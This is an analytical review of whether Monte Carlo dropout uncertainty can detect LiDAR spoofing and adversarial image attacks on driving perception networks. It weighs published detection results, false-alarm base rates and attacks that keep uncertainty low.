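A defence that compares reports from several sensors or vehicles uses this estimate. If another car reports a pedestrian whom this car's scanner has not detected, either something hides the pedestrian from this car or one of the reports is false. To tell these cases apart, the car needs an estimate of which parts of the ground are currently visible to its scanner. Earlier systems often assumed that the visible area was a circle or a cone, but a lorry alongside the car can block part of that area.

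Hallyburton and colleagues first adapted two methods from computer graphics. Ray tracing takes the furthest laser return in each direction and treats everything up to it as visible. A concave hull is a close-fitting outline around all the points. Both methods treat every point as real, so false points can cause large errors. If a wall stands 10 metres away and an attacker adds one point 60 metres away in the same direction, ray tracing extends the wedge of ground it marks as visible from 10 to 60 metres, making its area 36 times as large. With 100 to 150 false points per scan, fewer than published attacks have injected, these classical methods lost between 18% and 60% of their precision, which is the share of cells labelled visible that really are visible.

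The proposed replacement is a U-Net, a segmentation network that condenses its input into features and then expands them, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the first stage to the second. The system projects the points onto a flat overhead view, then discards those that are very far away or very high, such as returns from treetops. The U-Net gives each cell a probability of being visible, and the system counts the cell as visible if that probability exceeds a limit such as 0.7. The alarm flags cells whose standard deviation across dropout passes exceeds the limit set on clean scans.

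### What the accuracy tables measure

The study used scans from the driving simulator CARLA, from nuScenes (recorded drives in Boston and Singapore), and from a small robot that the researchers drove indoors. They made attacked copies of the scans in two ways, by adding dense clusters of points that imitate objects and by scattering points over the whole area. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary network and an MC dropout network, once on clean scans and once on attacked ones. They then tested each of these 12 networks on the clean and attacked versions of all three datasets, which gave 72 combinations.

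The table gives F1 scores for networks trained and tested on attacked scans. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of truly visible cells that the network finds. The first number in each pair is for the ordinary network and the second is for MC dropout.

| Tested on | Trained on CARLA | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on indoor robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.81 |
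| nuScenes | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.69 / 0.74 |
| Indoor robot | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.86 |

MC dropout scored 0.02 to 0.03 lower when the training scans came from CARLA or nuScenes, and 0.04 to 0.06 higher when they came from the robot. Averaged over the nine pairings, both types of network scored 0.83. The resistance to attack therefore comes from training on attacked scans, and MC dropout has little effect on it.

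These scores have two limitations. The correct answers came from running visibility algorithms on the data afterwards, so the scores measure how well a network reproduces the output of those algorithms. The networks also trained on the kinds of attack they later faced, so the scores don't show how the networks would cope with a new kind, which the alarm is supposed to handle.

### The evidence for the alarm

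The evidence for the alarm is one set of example maps and a short description of them. When a network trained only on clean scans received a scan with scattered false points, its uncertainty map became much brighter than on clean data, but its estimate of the visible area was already badly wrong. A network trained on attacked scans estimated the area well on both clean and attacked scans.

This supports premise 5 to some extent. The network had never been trained on spoofing, and its output varied widely between dropout passes when it was wrong, which is when a warning matters. But the vehicle also lost the visibility estimate it needs to compare reports. Training on attacked scans would protect the estimate, but if uncertainty rises because an attack is unfamiliar, it should then rise less. A vehicle could run two networks, using one trained on attacks for the estimate and one trained without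 them for the alarm. Hallyburton and colleagues do not show how a network trained on one kind of attack responds to another.

The paper and its appendices don't give a detection rate, false-alarm rate or AUROC for the alarm, or a value for the limit. The example maps show only the scattered points. Dense clusters are probably harder to notice because they look more like real objects, and they are more dangerous because they can make a vehicle brake for an obstacle that isn't there.

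An unfamiliar but harmless place might trigger the same alarm. The 72 combinations include many tests in such places, but the paper reports only their accuracy. For example, the ordinary network trained on clean indoor scans had an F1 score of 0.87 indoors and 0.80 on the streets of nuScenes. If the MC dropout version's uncertainty rises as much on a clean street as it does under spoofing, the alarm would sound throughout a normal drive. The researchers could check this with the networks and scans they already have.

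They also do not test the alarm against an adaptive attacker.

The speed is uncertain too. They report that the whole visibility pipeline runs at more than 50 scans a second but don't say how many dropout passes that includes. If it includes only one, running ten in sequence would cut the rate to about 5 scans a second. They say in their appendix that mobile robots often need more than 10 to 20. Running the passes in parallel might close the gap.

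Finally, they do not compare the spread with the uncertainty of a single pass. The ordinary network also gives each cell a probability, and spoofing may move many of those probabilities towards 0.5. If it does, their entropy would raise the same alarm with a fraction of the computation.

### Detecting attacks on camera images

Much more evidence exists on attacks against cameras, and it comes from uncertainty computed in a single forward pass. In *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) observe that attacked street photographs produce unusual entropy maps. They average three uncertainty measures over the whole image: the entropy, 1 minus the highest class probability, and a measure of how close the top two class probabilities are. They also include the average probability of each of the 19 Cityscapes classes, for a total of 22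 numbers per image.

Maag and Fischer compared four detectors based on these numbers. The simplest applies a threshold to the average entropy, and two others learn the normal range of all 22 numbers from clean images. The last is a logistic regression, a statistical classifier, trained on clean images and on images altered by one weak attack. They then tested it on other attacks, since a real attacker is unlikely to use the one in the training set.

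The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attacks a network by changing every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. Its iterative version repeats this in smaller steps. An attack designed for segmentation removes one class, such as pedestrians, from the label map and leaves the rest unchanged. Some attacks make the network output the label map of a different street, and others place a disruptive patch in the scene.

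In the best cases, the detectors classified every image correctly. For DeepLabv3+, the logistic regression was 96.89% accurate at detecting the removal of pedestrians, although only about 15% of pixels had wrong labels. Maag and Fischer expected this attack to be hard to detect because it leaves most of the image alone.

The detectors did worse against the iterative attack when it aimed for any wrong label. Under this attack, the network often confidently assigns a few wrong classes to large areas, so the average entropy can fall below its normal value. To detect this drop, a detector needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, but the rule Hallyburton and colleagues propose has only an upper limit.

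*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) extends the test to five networks and more attacks, and reports an average accuracy of 89.36%. Attacks on the two transformers, SETR and SegFormer, were harder to detect, partly because they changed fewer labels. The logistic regression did best on the transformers, but detectors trained without attack examples did better on DDRNet, a convolutional network. Training a detector on one attack therefore does not always help it detect others.

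These accuracies are optimistic because the researchers tried 40 thresholds for each test and reported the best result. A vehicle's threshold has to be set before anyone knows which attack the vehicle will face. The researchers also assume that the attacker may know everything about the segmentation network but does not know the detector.

*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test that pooled five kinds of disturbance at five strengths, so one threshold had to work for all of them. On a small SegFormer, the logistic regression's AUROC was 0.748 and plain entropy's was 0.716.

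| Detector | FGSM | Iterative attack | Removal of cars | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one pass | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.450 | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.716 |
| Feature squeezing, three passes | 0.971 | 0.982 | 0.780 | 0.642 | 0.654 | 0.807 |
| Redundant output code, one pass | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.759 | 0.685 | 0.644 | 0.802 |

Feature squeezing compares the predictions for an image with those for simplified copies of it. Görnhardt and colleagues' own method, the redundant output code, represents each pixel's class with more binary outputs than necessary and measures how far these outputs contradict one another.

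Entropy tended to be slightly lower for images with the cars removed than for clean ones, so flagging images with high entropy would be worse than guessing. This differs greatly from Maag and Fischer's 96.89%, but they used another network, removed another class and chose the best threshold for that attack. They also allowed larger changes to the pixels, which probably matters a great deal. The redundant code's AUROC on the same attack rose from 0.613 at the lowest strength to 0.919 at the highest.

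The low figures for noise are less worrying than they look, because weak noise hardly affected the segmentation and there was little to warn about. Missing cars are a serious failure even when the overall segmentation score barely drops. If a network loses the car class and labels the other 18 classes as before, its mIoU falls by only about a nineteenth, but the vehicle can no longer locate other cars.

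The stricter test also confirmed that a stronger attack can be harder to detect. At its highest strength, the iterative attack reduced mIoU to 2.7% of its normal value, but both entropy and the redundant code detected it less well than at medium strength.

These studies show that many attacks change the uncertainty of a segmentation network, sometimes enough for near-perfect detection. None of the detectors uses MC dropout, however, so the studies do not show that it adds anything. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* that methods for estimating an image classifier's confidence often fail to detect unfamiliar or attacked inputs.

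### Setting the limit

A limit that is strict for one cell of an uncertainty map can be loose for a whole scan, because the map has many cells. If one clean cell in 100,000 exceeds the limit, a clean scan of 256 by 256 cells (65,536 in total) would contain 0.66 flagged cells on average. If the cells were independent, 48% of clean scans would contain at least one. The true share would be lower because neighbouring cells tend to exceed the limit together, but the alarm still needs a second rule for the whole scan. For example, it could sound only when a scan has more flagged cells than 99% of clean scans. Hallyburton and colleagues do not specify such a rule.

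Moving either limit trades false alarms for missed attacks. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) studies alarms for wrong predictions of how other road users will move. Its method can keep either the false-alarm rate or the miss rate below 5%, but cannot strongly bound both at once. The observed miss rate was also higher than the theory predicted. The detector defined an anomaly as a cost in the top 5% of its predictions, whereas the person who labelled the data used a broader definition.

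Clean scans are enough to set a spoofing alarm's false-alarm rate. Measuring its miss rate requires testing it against attacks, and the result applies only to the attacks tested.

Even the false-alarm rate takes a lot of data to establish. If an alarm raises no false alarms on n independent clean scans, its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 independent scans with no false alarms. The nuScenes validation set that Hallyburton and colleagues used has 6,019 scans, enough to show a rate below about one in 2,000 if the scans were independent. But they come from only 150 scenes, each 20 seconds long, and successive scans of one street are very similar. If each scene counts as a single observation, the set can only show a rate below about 2%.

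The false alarm rate can also rise between tuning and use. *RESCUE* (2026) examines alarms for robots controlled by models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. With a threshold chosen to give a 5% false alarm rate on validation data, the rate on new data was 7.25% for one model and 7.04% for another.

### How many alarms are real

Let d be the share of attacked frames that the alarm detects, f the share of clean frames on which it sounds, and π the share of all frames that are under attack. The probability that an alarm is real is

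dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose the alarm detects 95% of attacked frames, sounds on 1% of clean ones, and one frame in 10,000 is under attack. In a million frames, 95 of the 100 attacked frames trigger the alarm, and so do 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. At 20 frames a second, the vehicle would have about 12 false alarms a minute.

One attacked frame in 10,000 is also a high rate, about one every eight minutes. A ten-second attack contains 200 frames, so to reach that rate, such attacks would have to happen about once every 28 hours of driving. If only one frame in a million were under attack, about one alarm in 10,500 would be real.

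The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real at the original attack rate. That would still mean about seven false alarms an hour. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects intruders in computer networks. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most detectors of unusual network activity still have false-alarm rates of around 1%, and only a few reach 0.1%.

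Camera attack detectors are no better. Maag and colleagues' safety measure is the share of attacks detected at a 5% false-alarm rate, which at 20 frames a second means one false alarm every second. At that false-alarm rate, Görnhardt and colleagues' redundant code detected 31.9% of the attacks that removed cars. If one frame in 10,000 were attacked, about one in 1,600 of its alarms would be real.

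A related alarm was also correct less often when collisions were rare. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a small network to predict whether a vehicle's planned path will lead to a collision. In each test, they set the alarm threshold to catch half of the collisions. In simulated emergencies, where about half of the samples were collisions, 95.0% of the alarms were correct. On recordings of ordinary driving, between 46.5% and 63.1% were correct, depending on the planning system. The tests differ in other ways, but the rarity of collisions in ordinary driving probably explains much of the drop. Their best monitor separated safe from dangerous plans better than MC dropout and deep ensembles did, although it used information from inside the planner that those methods do not use.

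### Combining frames and sensors

Raising the alarm only after several flagged frames in a row would reduce false alarms. If clean frames were flagged independently, each with a probability of 1%, a run of three would begin at about one frame in a million, or once every 14 hours. Waiting for the third frame would delay the alarm by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. An attack lasting a second or more would almost certainly still trigger the alarm, provided its frames were also flagged independently.

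Real frames are far from independent, because whatever confuses the network in one frame is usually still there in the next. Suppose the alarm sounds on 1% of clean frames, and each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. False alarms then last ten frames on average, and 81% last at least three. Requiring three in a row therefore still leaves about one false alarm a minute. More dropout passes would not help, because they reduce only the random error in measuring the spread, and the predictions would still differ between passes on an odd-looking street.

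Successive frames are more useful if the vehicle checks whether they are physically consistent. A real parked car stays in place as the scanner moves past it, while false points may jump around or appear suddenly. Real objects also block the laser, so the scan should have an empty shadow behind them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, lists several detectors built on such checks. ADoPT looks for points that are inconsistent over time, Shadow-Catcher examines the shadows of suspected ghost objects, and PhyScout checks consistency over both time and space. These methods look for traces of spoofing, whereas disagreement between dropout passes could have many causes.

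Other sensors can supply more independent evidence. A hypothetical second check compares the scan with camera or radar data, and it also detects 95% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate. If the vehicle reacts only when both checks raise an alarm and their errors are independent, it detects 90% of attacked frames, and the share of alarms that are real rises from 0.94% to about 47%. But dense fog affects both cameras and laser scanners, so their errors will sometimes coincide. An attacker might also target both sensors at once, though that takes more effort.

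Comparing sensors requires accounting for what each one can see, which was the original reason for estimating visibility. If spoofing has corrupted that estimate, the comparison may treat a correct reading as false. Once the alarm sounds, the vehicle should therefore stop relying on its visibility estimate for the flagged area and use the other sensors directly.

### What the vehicle should do

Hallyburton and colleagues suggest three responses to high uncertainty: checking the visibility estimate against other sensors, watching the laser data for consistency over time, and changing the planned path to reduce risk. Checking other sensors requires some computation. Changing course or braking can inconvenience passengers and may cause an accident if another vehicle is following closely.

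The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on this cost. Let H be the harm that a correct response prevents and C the cost of an unnecessary one. Responding to every alarm pays off on average when f is below

f* = dπH / ((1 − π)C).

If the alarm detects 95% of attacked frames and one frame in 10,000 is attacked, this limit is about 9.5% when the harm is 1,000 times the cost, and about 0.1% when it is ten times the cost. An alarm with a 1% false-positive rate could therefore be reliable enough to trigger a radar check but far too unreliable to trigger the brakes.

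*RESCUE* applied the same reasoning to its robot monitors. The first model's monitor caught 87.9% of failures, but acting on its alarms would help only if the false-alarm rate were below 1.01%, and the actual rate was 7.25%. The second model's monitor caught 51.9% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 7.04%, well above its limit of 0.45%. In both cases the robots would have done better without the intervention. Even a monitor that caught every failure of the first model would have needed a false-alarm rate below about 3%, because failures were too rare to justify more interruptions.

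Existing safety systems handle this trade-off in different ways. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts lift doors with Auto GCAS, a system that takes control of an aircraft to stop it from hitting the ground. Lift doors may reopen for no reason many times as long as they never close on a person. Auto GCAS must rarely intervene unnecessarily because doing so disrupts the mission, and pilots came to trust it only because such interventions were very rare. A car that brakes for false alarms is more like the aircraft than the lift.

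Braking can still be worthwhile when danger is common. Xiong and colleagues made a simulated car brake to a standstill whenever their monitor predicted a high risk of collision, and the collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. The simulator contained only dangerous situations, so the result does not show how often the car would stop needlessly on an ordinary trip.

Another problem, which collision monitors mostly avoid, is that an attacker may want to trigger a spoofing alarm. If high uncertainty always makes the car stop, an attacker could easily block a road by scattering enough false points to confuse the network. A milder response would be to treat flagged cells as unseen. The car would then slow down as it does near a blind corner, and it would not use its own scan to accept or reject another vehicle's report about that area.

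## Attacks that leave uncertainty low

An attacker who scatters false points to set off the alarm wants high uncertainty. A more dangerous attacker wants the network to be wrong while its dropout passes agree, so that the vehicle acts on the false output. Under premise 5, the passes should disagree even when an attacker tries to make them agree. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test this prediction on their LiDAR alarm, so most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where researchers have disputed it since 2017.

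### The early case for detection

There is an argument that Monte Carlo dropout should detect adversarial images. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and photographs of real things occupy only a thin region of the space of all images, called the data manifold. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that a network labels it "dog" while people still see a cat, the result is neither an ordinary cat picture nor an ordinary dog picture, so it should lie just off the manifold. The network has had no training there, so its predictions should vary between dropout passes.

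*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first dropout detector based on this idea. The detector combined the variance over 50 passes with a density estimate, which measures how close an image's internal features lie to those of training images with the predicted label. Tested on four attacks, one of them in two versions, it reached an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.90 on photographs of house numbers and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. It was trained on examples of the same attacks, so these figures probably overstate its performance on new ones.

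Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, attacked four kinds of Bayesian network, including MC dropout. Uncertainty rose under attack in all four, much as it did with random noise. However, they tested only a one-step attack on MNIST. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) also found higher uncertainty on attacked images, but warned that much more research was needed.

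Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, tested attacks on larger photographs of cats and dogs. With 20 dropout passes, mutual information detected attacked images with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the attack. Predictive entropy scored between 0.05 and 0.48, worse than guessing, because attacked images tended to have lower entropy than ordinary ones. They did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence.

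Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later defeated the detector developed by Feinman and colleagues. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024), an audit of this line of work, recounts the attack.

### From disagreement back to agreement

An attack designed only to reduce accuracy can also lower uncertainty. In a two-class network, for example, dropout might raise the correct class's lead in raw score by 1 in half of the passes and lower it by 1 in the other half.

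| Average lead of the correct class | Its probability in the two kinds of pass | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (clean image) | 0.998 and 0.982 | 0.008 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.23 |
| −5 | 0.018 and 0.002 | 0.008 |
| −8 | 0.0009 and 0.0001 | 0.0004 |

The dropout passes disagree most at the point where the predicted label changes, so an attack that stops there is easy to notice. If the attack continues, the wrong class scores far above the others in every pass, and the prediction for the attacked image ends up with lower uncertainty than the prediction for the original.

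The results of Feinman and colleagues already showed this pattern. They ran two versions of an iterative attack on CIFAR-10. When the attack stopped as soon as the predicted label changed, 83.4% of the attacked images had a higher dropout variance than their originals. When it ran well past that point, only 4.0% did. On MNIST, the share fell from 99.2% to 60.7%. Their combined detector still caught the longer attack on CIFAR-10, probably because the density estimate fell for 98.8% of the images. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes the same two stages, with uncertainty rising until the prediction flips and falling afterwards.

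Using mutual information instead of entropy does not solve the problem. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, which attacks lower as a side effect of raising the probability of a wrong class. If the average probability of the wrong class reaches 0.99 in a two-class problem, entropy is 0.08 bits, and mutual information can be no higher, however much the dropout passes differ.

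Dropout may make such agreement easier to reach, because whatever misleads the trained network is likely to mislead most of its thinned versions. Smith and Gal looked for places where this happens. They used a second network to compress each MNIST digit into two numbers, then computed the dropout uncertainty at each point on the resulting two-dimensional map of possible images. They found "holes" far from the real digits, where the dropout network confidently labelled meaningless images, including a shapeless smear that it classified as a 2.

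Pooling the passes of several separately trained dropout networks removed some of the holes in the uncertainty estimate. But when Ledda and colleagues aimed attacks at the uncertainty itself, an ensemble of five separately trained networks was the least robust of the methods they compared, and MC dropout tended to be the most robust. At the largest perturbation they tested, the variance fell to around one millionth for the ensemble and one ten-thousandth for a network trained with dropout.

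### Errors in the earlier evaluations

Feng and colleagues read the published code behind several claims that Bayesian networks resist or detect attacks. They found three errors in Smith and Gal's code.

1. *Batch normalisation stayed in training mode.* The code switched the whole network to training mode, not just the dropout layers. Since clean, noisy and attacked images went through separately, the outputs could reveal which group an image belonged to.
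2. *The noisy images were almost blank.* The test included images with random noise, to check that the detector did not simply react to any change. Their pixel values ran up to 255, but the code cut them off at 1. This removed most of the content, made the noisy images nearly identical and gave them very low epistemic uncertainty.
3. *The code applied the softmax twice when it generated the attacks.* A second softmax turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27. The attacks therefore worked from distorted outputs and were weaker than intended.

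The blank images alone could explain a result like Smith and Gal's. If half of the harmless images are blank, every blank image scores below the attacked ones, and the detector does no better than chance at separating clean from attacked images, the AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, slightly above the best reported value of 0.73.

After correcting the code, Feng and colleagues rejected the most uncertain images step by step and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy stayed flat or fell, whereas a working detector would have raised it by removing attacked images. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. They did not recalculate the AUROC, so there is no corrected figure to compare with the 0.73.

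### Half clean, half attacked

In their own test, Feng and colleagues applied selective prediction to an equal mix of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images at rates from 0% to 99%, in steps of one percentage point, and computed the accuracy on the accepted images at each rate. The average selective accuracy is the mean of these accuracies.

To interpret the score, suppose half of the images are attacked, and the network labels every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly. Accuracy is then 50% without rejection. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half of the images are gone. The worst detector rejects all the clean images first, so accuracy falls to zero. Random rejection keeps accuracy at 50%.

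*Attacking Bayes* draws straight lines between these points, which gives a maximum of 87.5% and a minimum of 12.5%. The exact curves bend. After a perfect detector has rejected a share r of the images, with r at most 0.5, the accuracy is 0.5 / (1 − r). At r = 0.25 that is 67%, whereas the straight line gives 75%. Integrating the exact curves gives

maximum = 0.5 + 0.5 ln 2 ≈ 84.7%,

minimum = 0.5 − 0.5 ln 2 ≈ 15.3%.

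The attacker in this test knows the whole model and can change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, which is 8 levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10. The table compares one-step and iterative attacks on accuracy, and a combined attack on accuracy and uncertainty. It also includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a Markov chain method that approximates the true posterior much better than dropout but requires too much computation for large networks. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothes.

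| Method and data | One-step | Iterative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| MC dropout, MNIST | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MC dropout, Fashion-MNIST | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| HMC, MNIST | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| HMC, Fashion-MNIST | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |

Against the iterative attack, MC dropout on CIFAR-10 scored 22.9%, far below the 50% expected from random rejection and not far above the minimum. The network was usually more certain about attacked images than about clean ones, even though the attack aimed only to reduce accuracy. Discarding the most uncertain images would therefore remove mostly clean ones. The randomness of dropout did not protect the network either, although each prediction averaged 100 passes and the attacker could not know which units they would drop.

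The combined attack lowered the score a little further on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST but not on MNIST, so it is not the strongest attack possible. Feng and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise their attacks fully.

HMC did much better than dropout. On MNIST it stayed above 50% even under the combined attack, so the paper's conclusion that all the methods failed is too broad for this case. A better approximation of the posterior seems to help, which fits Smith and Gal's view that dropout fails because its approximation is crude. But HMC also fell below 50% on Fashion-MNIST, and its network had only about 100,000 parameters.

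Feng and colleagues then tested whether an attacker can keep unfamiliar images from being detected. They mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers, which the network can only label wrongly, and altered the house numbers to make the network less uncertain about them. MC dropout scored 77.5% before the attack, reasonably close to the maximum, and 15.3% afterwards, the minimum. The network was then more uncertain about almost all the familiar images than about the altered unfamiliar ones. On MNIST, with images of clothes as the unfamiliar ones, the score fell from 83.9% to 20.0% for MC dropout and to 47.2% for HMC.

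These tests used predictive entropy because Feng and colleagues had found no advantage in mutual information. The paper reporting the tests does not study how detection changes with smaller alterations, and it warns that some results may not carry over to other data or networks.

### Theory for idealised networks

The theoretical argument for Bayesian detection applies to better approximations than dropout. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that a model has no adversarial examples if its output stays the same under every transformation that preserves the class, such as shifting the image, and its confidence is low on any input far from the training data. Every input the model classifies confidently is then close to a training image or a transformed copy of one. Because the output varies continuously, the predicted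 class cannot change within that short distance.

Gal and Smith also address a counterexample to the manifold argument. Other researchers had trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres and found adversarial examples on the spheres themselves, where the data lie. Gal and Smith reply that the network did not meet the first condition. A network designed to ignore rotation would need only one training point from each sphere to classify all the others.

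Gal and Smith also ran HMC on an artificial version of MNIST for which they could calculate each image's probability. The model was more uncertain about less probable images, and attacked images had low probability. But MC dropout does not meet the second condition. They describe holes in its uncertainty, and the dropout networks of Djupskås and colleagues were as confident in a gap in their training data as they were on the data itself.

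Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, object that nobody knows how to check these conditions in practice, since the first requires knowing every symmetry of the data. Their own theorem applies to attacks that follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output fastest. When a network fits the data perfectly, the harmful changes lead away from the manifold. For every such network, another fits equally well but has the opposite gradient in those directions. These gradients cancel when averaged over the posterior, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

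The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, the exact posterior and data on a flat subspace. MC dropout satisfies none of these assumptions in practice, and since its passes are all variations of one network, there is little reason to expect their slopes to cancel. The theorem also concerns keeping predictions correct, not detecting when they are wrong. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have easily fooled uncertainty-based detectors.

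Their experiments seemed to extend the theory to finite networks. An HMC network reportedly kept 97.0% accuracy on MNIST under an iterative attack. Feng and colleagues, who do not dispute the theorem, traced this result to numerical errors that had left many of the attacks without a usable gradient. After correcting the errors, they measured 2.2% accuracy.

Uncertainty that grows with distance from the training data may not be enough to detect attacks either. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) studied a Gaussian process classifier, whose uncertainty usually grows this way more reliably than dropout's. They found that its confidence and uncertainty could both look normal while its output was wrong.

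Feng and colleagues also cite a proof by Florian Tramèr that detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them. Anyone with a reliable enough detector could use it to build a classifier that resists attacks, though this would take a great deal of computation. They say that after almost a decade of work, only training on attacked images has produced lasting robustness. A claim that a few dropout passes detect strong attacks would therefore need unusually good evidence.

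### Weak attacks that remain detectable

Attacks made with less skill or less information may still raise uncertainty. Under the one-step attack, MC dropout scored 77.0% on CIFAR-10, partly because the attack was weak and the network still labelled 26.5% of the attacked images correctly. Random rejection would have scored about 60% on this mixture and perfect rejection about 91%, so rejection by uncertainty achieved roughly half of the possible gain over random rejection.

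*Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) tested attacks on a classifier for landmines and unexploded shells. On one clean image, the classifier's uncertainty was 0.222. A one-step attack and an iterative attack both changed the label and raised the uncertainty well above that, the iterative attack by more. This is the opposite of what happened on CIFAR-10, perhaps because these attacks left the image near the boundary between classes. The paper's few example images are not enough to show how often an alarm based on uncertainty would work.

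Adding a lower limit on uncertainty might catch an attack that pushes uncertainty too low, but a good classifier is already very certain about many clean images, so the limit would have to be very low. An attacker who knew both limits could aim for the range between them.

### From small images to road scenes

Tests on CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, suggest that the drop in uncertainty is not limited to small images or to dropout. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) ran three strong attacks that changed each pixel by at most one level out of 255. The attacks were designed only to reduce accuracy, but they also lowered predictive entropy on most of the 16 datasets. Training on attacked images with a loss designed for the purpose raised uncertainty again.

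Other recent work still relies on small problems. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) used a Bayesian network with two layers of ten units to separate handwritten digits from unfamiliar images. Accepting only the images with the lowest entropy worked well until an attack targeted the uncertainty. Accuracy then fell sharply at every threshold. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks to withstand attacks. It tests them against the combined attack of Feng and colleagues and another attack that raises entropy, but only on MNIST and two small tabular datasets, one on wine and one on the energy efficiency of buildings.

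Ledda and colleagues also manipulated the uncertainty maps of a segmentation network. Attackers can cause false alarms as well as suppress real alarms.

The return to agreement should also occur in street photographs, because the softmax function causes it, rather than the image size. Maag and Fischer saw entropy drop on Cityscapes, which fits this explanation. None of their detectors, or those of Maag and colleagues, was tested against an attacker who knew about the detector.

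Segmentation makes it harder for an attacker to keep uncertainty low, because a false object in the label map needs an outline and uncertainty tends to be high along outlines. But the outlines of real objects are uncertain too, so high uncertainty along an edge does not alone reveal an attack.

The LiDAR visibility network classifies each grid cell as visible or not, as in the two-class example, so an attack that pushed a cell's score far enough to the wrong side would make the dropout passes agree. It is unclear whether laser pulses can do this. The image attacks above set every pixel to an exact value after the camera had taken the picture. A LiDAR spoofer has to hit a moving sensor with well-timed pulses, can add only a limited number of points and cannot place them perfectly, so many patterns that would work as digital edits may be impossible to produce with a laser.

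On the other hand, a spoofer can make changes large enough for people to notice, since nobody looks at the scan while the car is driving. In their tests, Hallyburton and colleagues spread the false points that raised uncertainty evenly over the area and did not try to keep the dropout passes in agreement. An attacker who tampers with the point data after the scan is not bound by the physical limits, and most closely resembles the attacker that Feng and colleagues tested.
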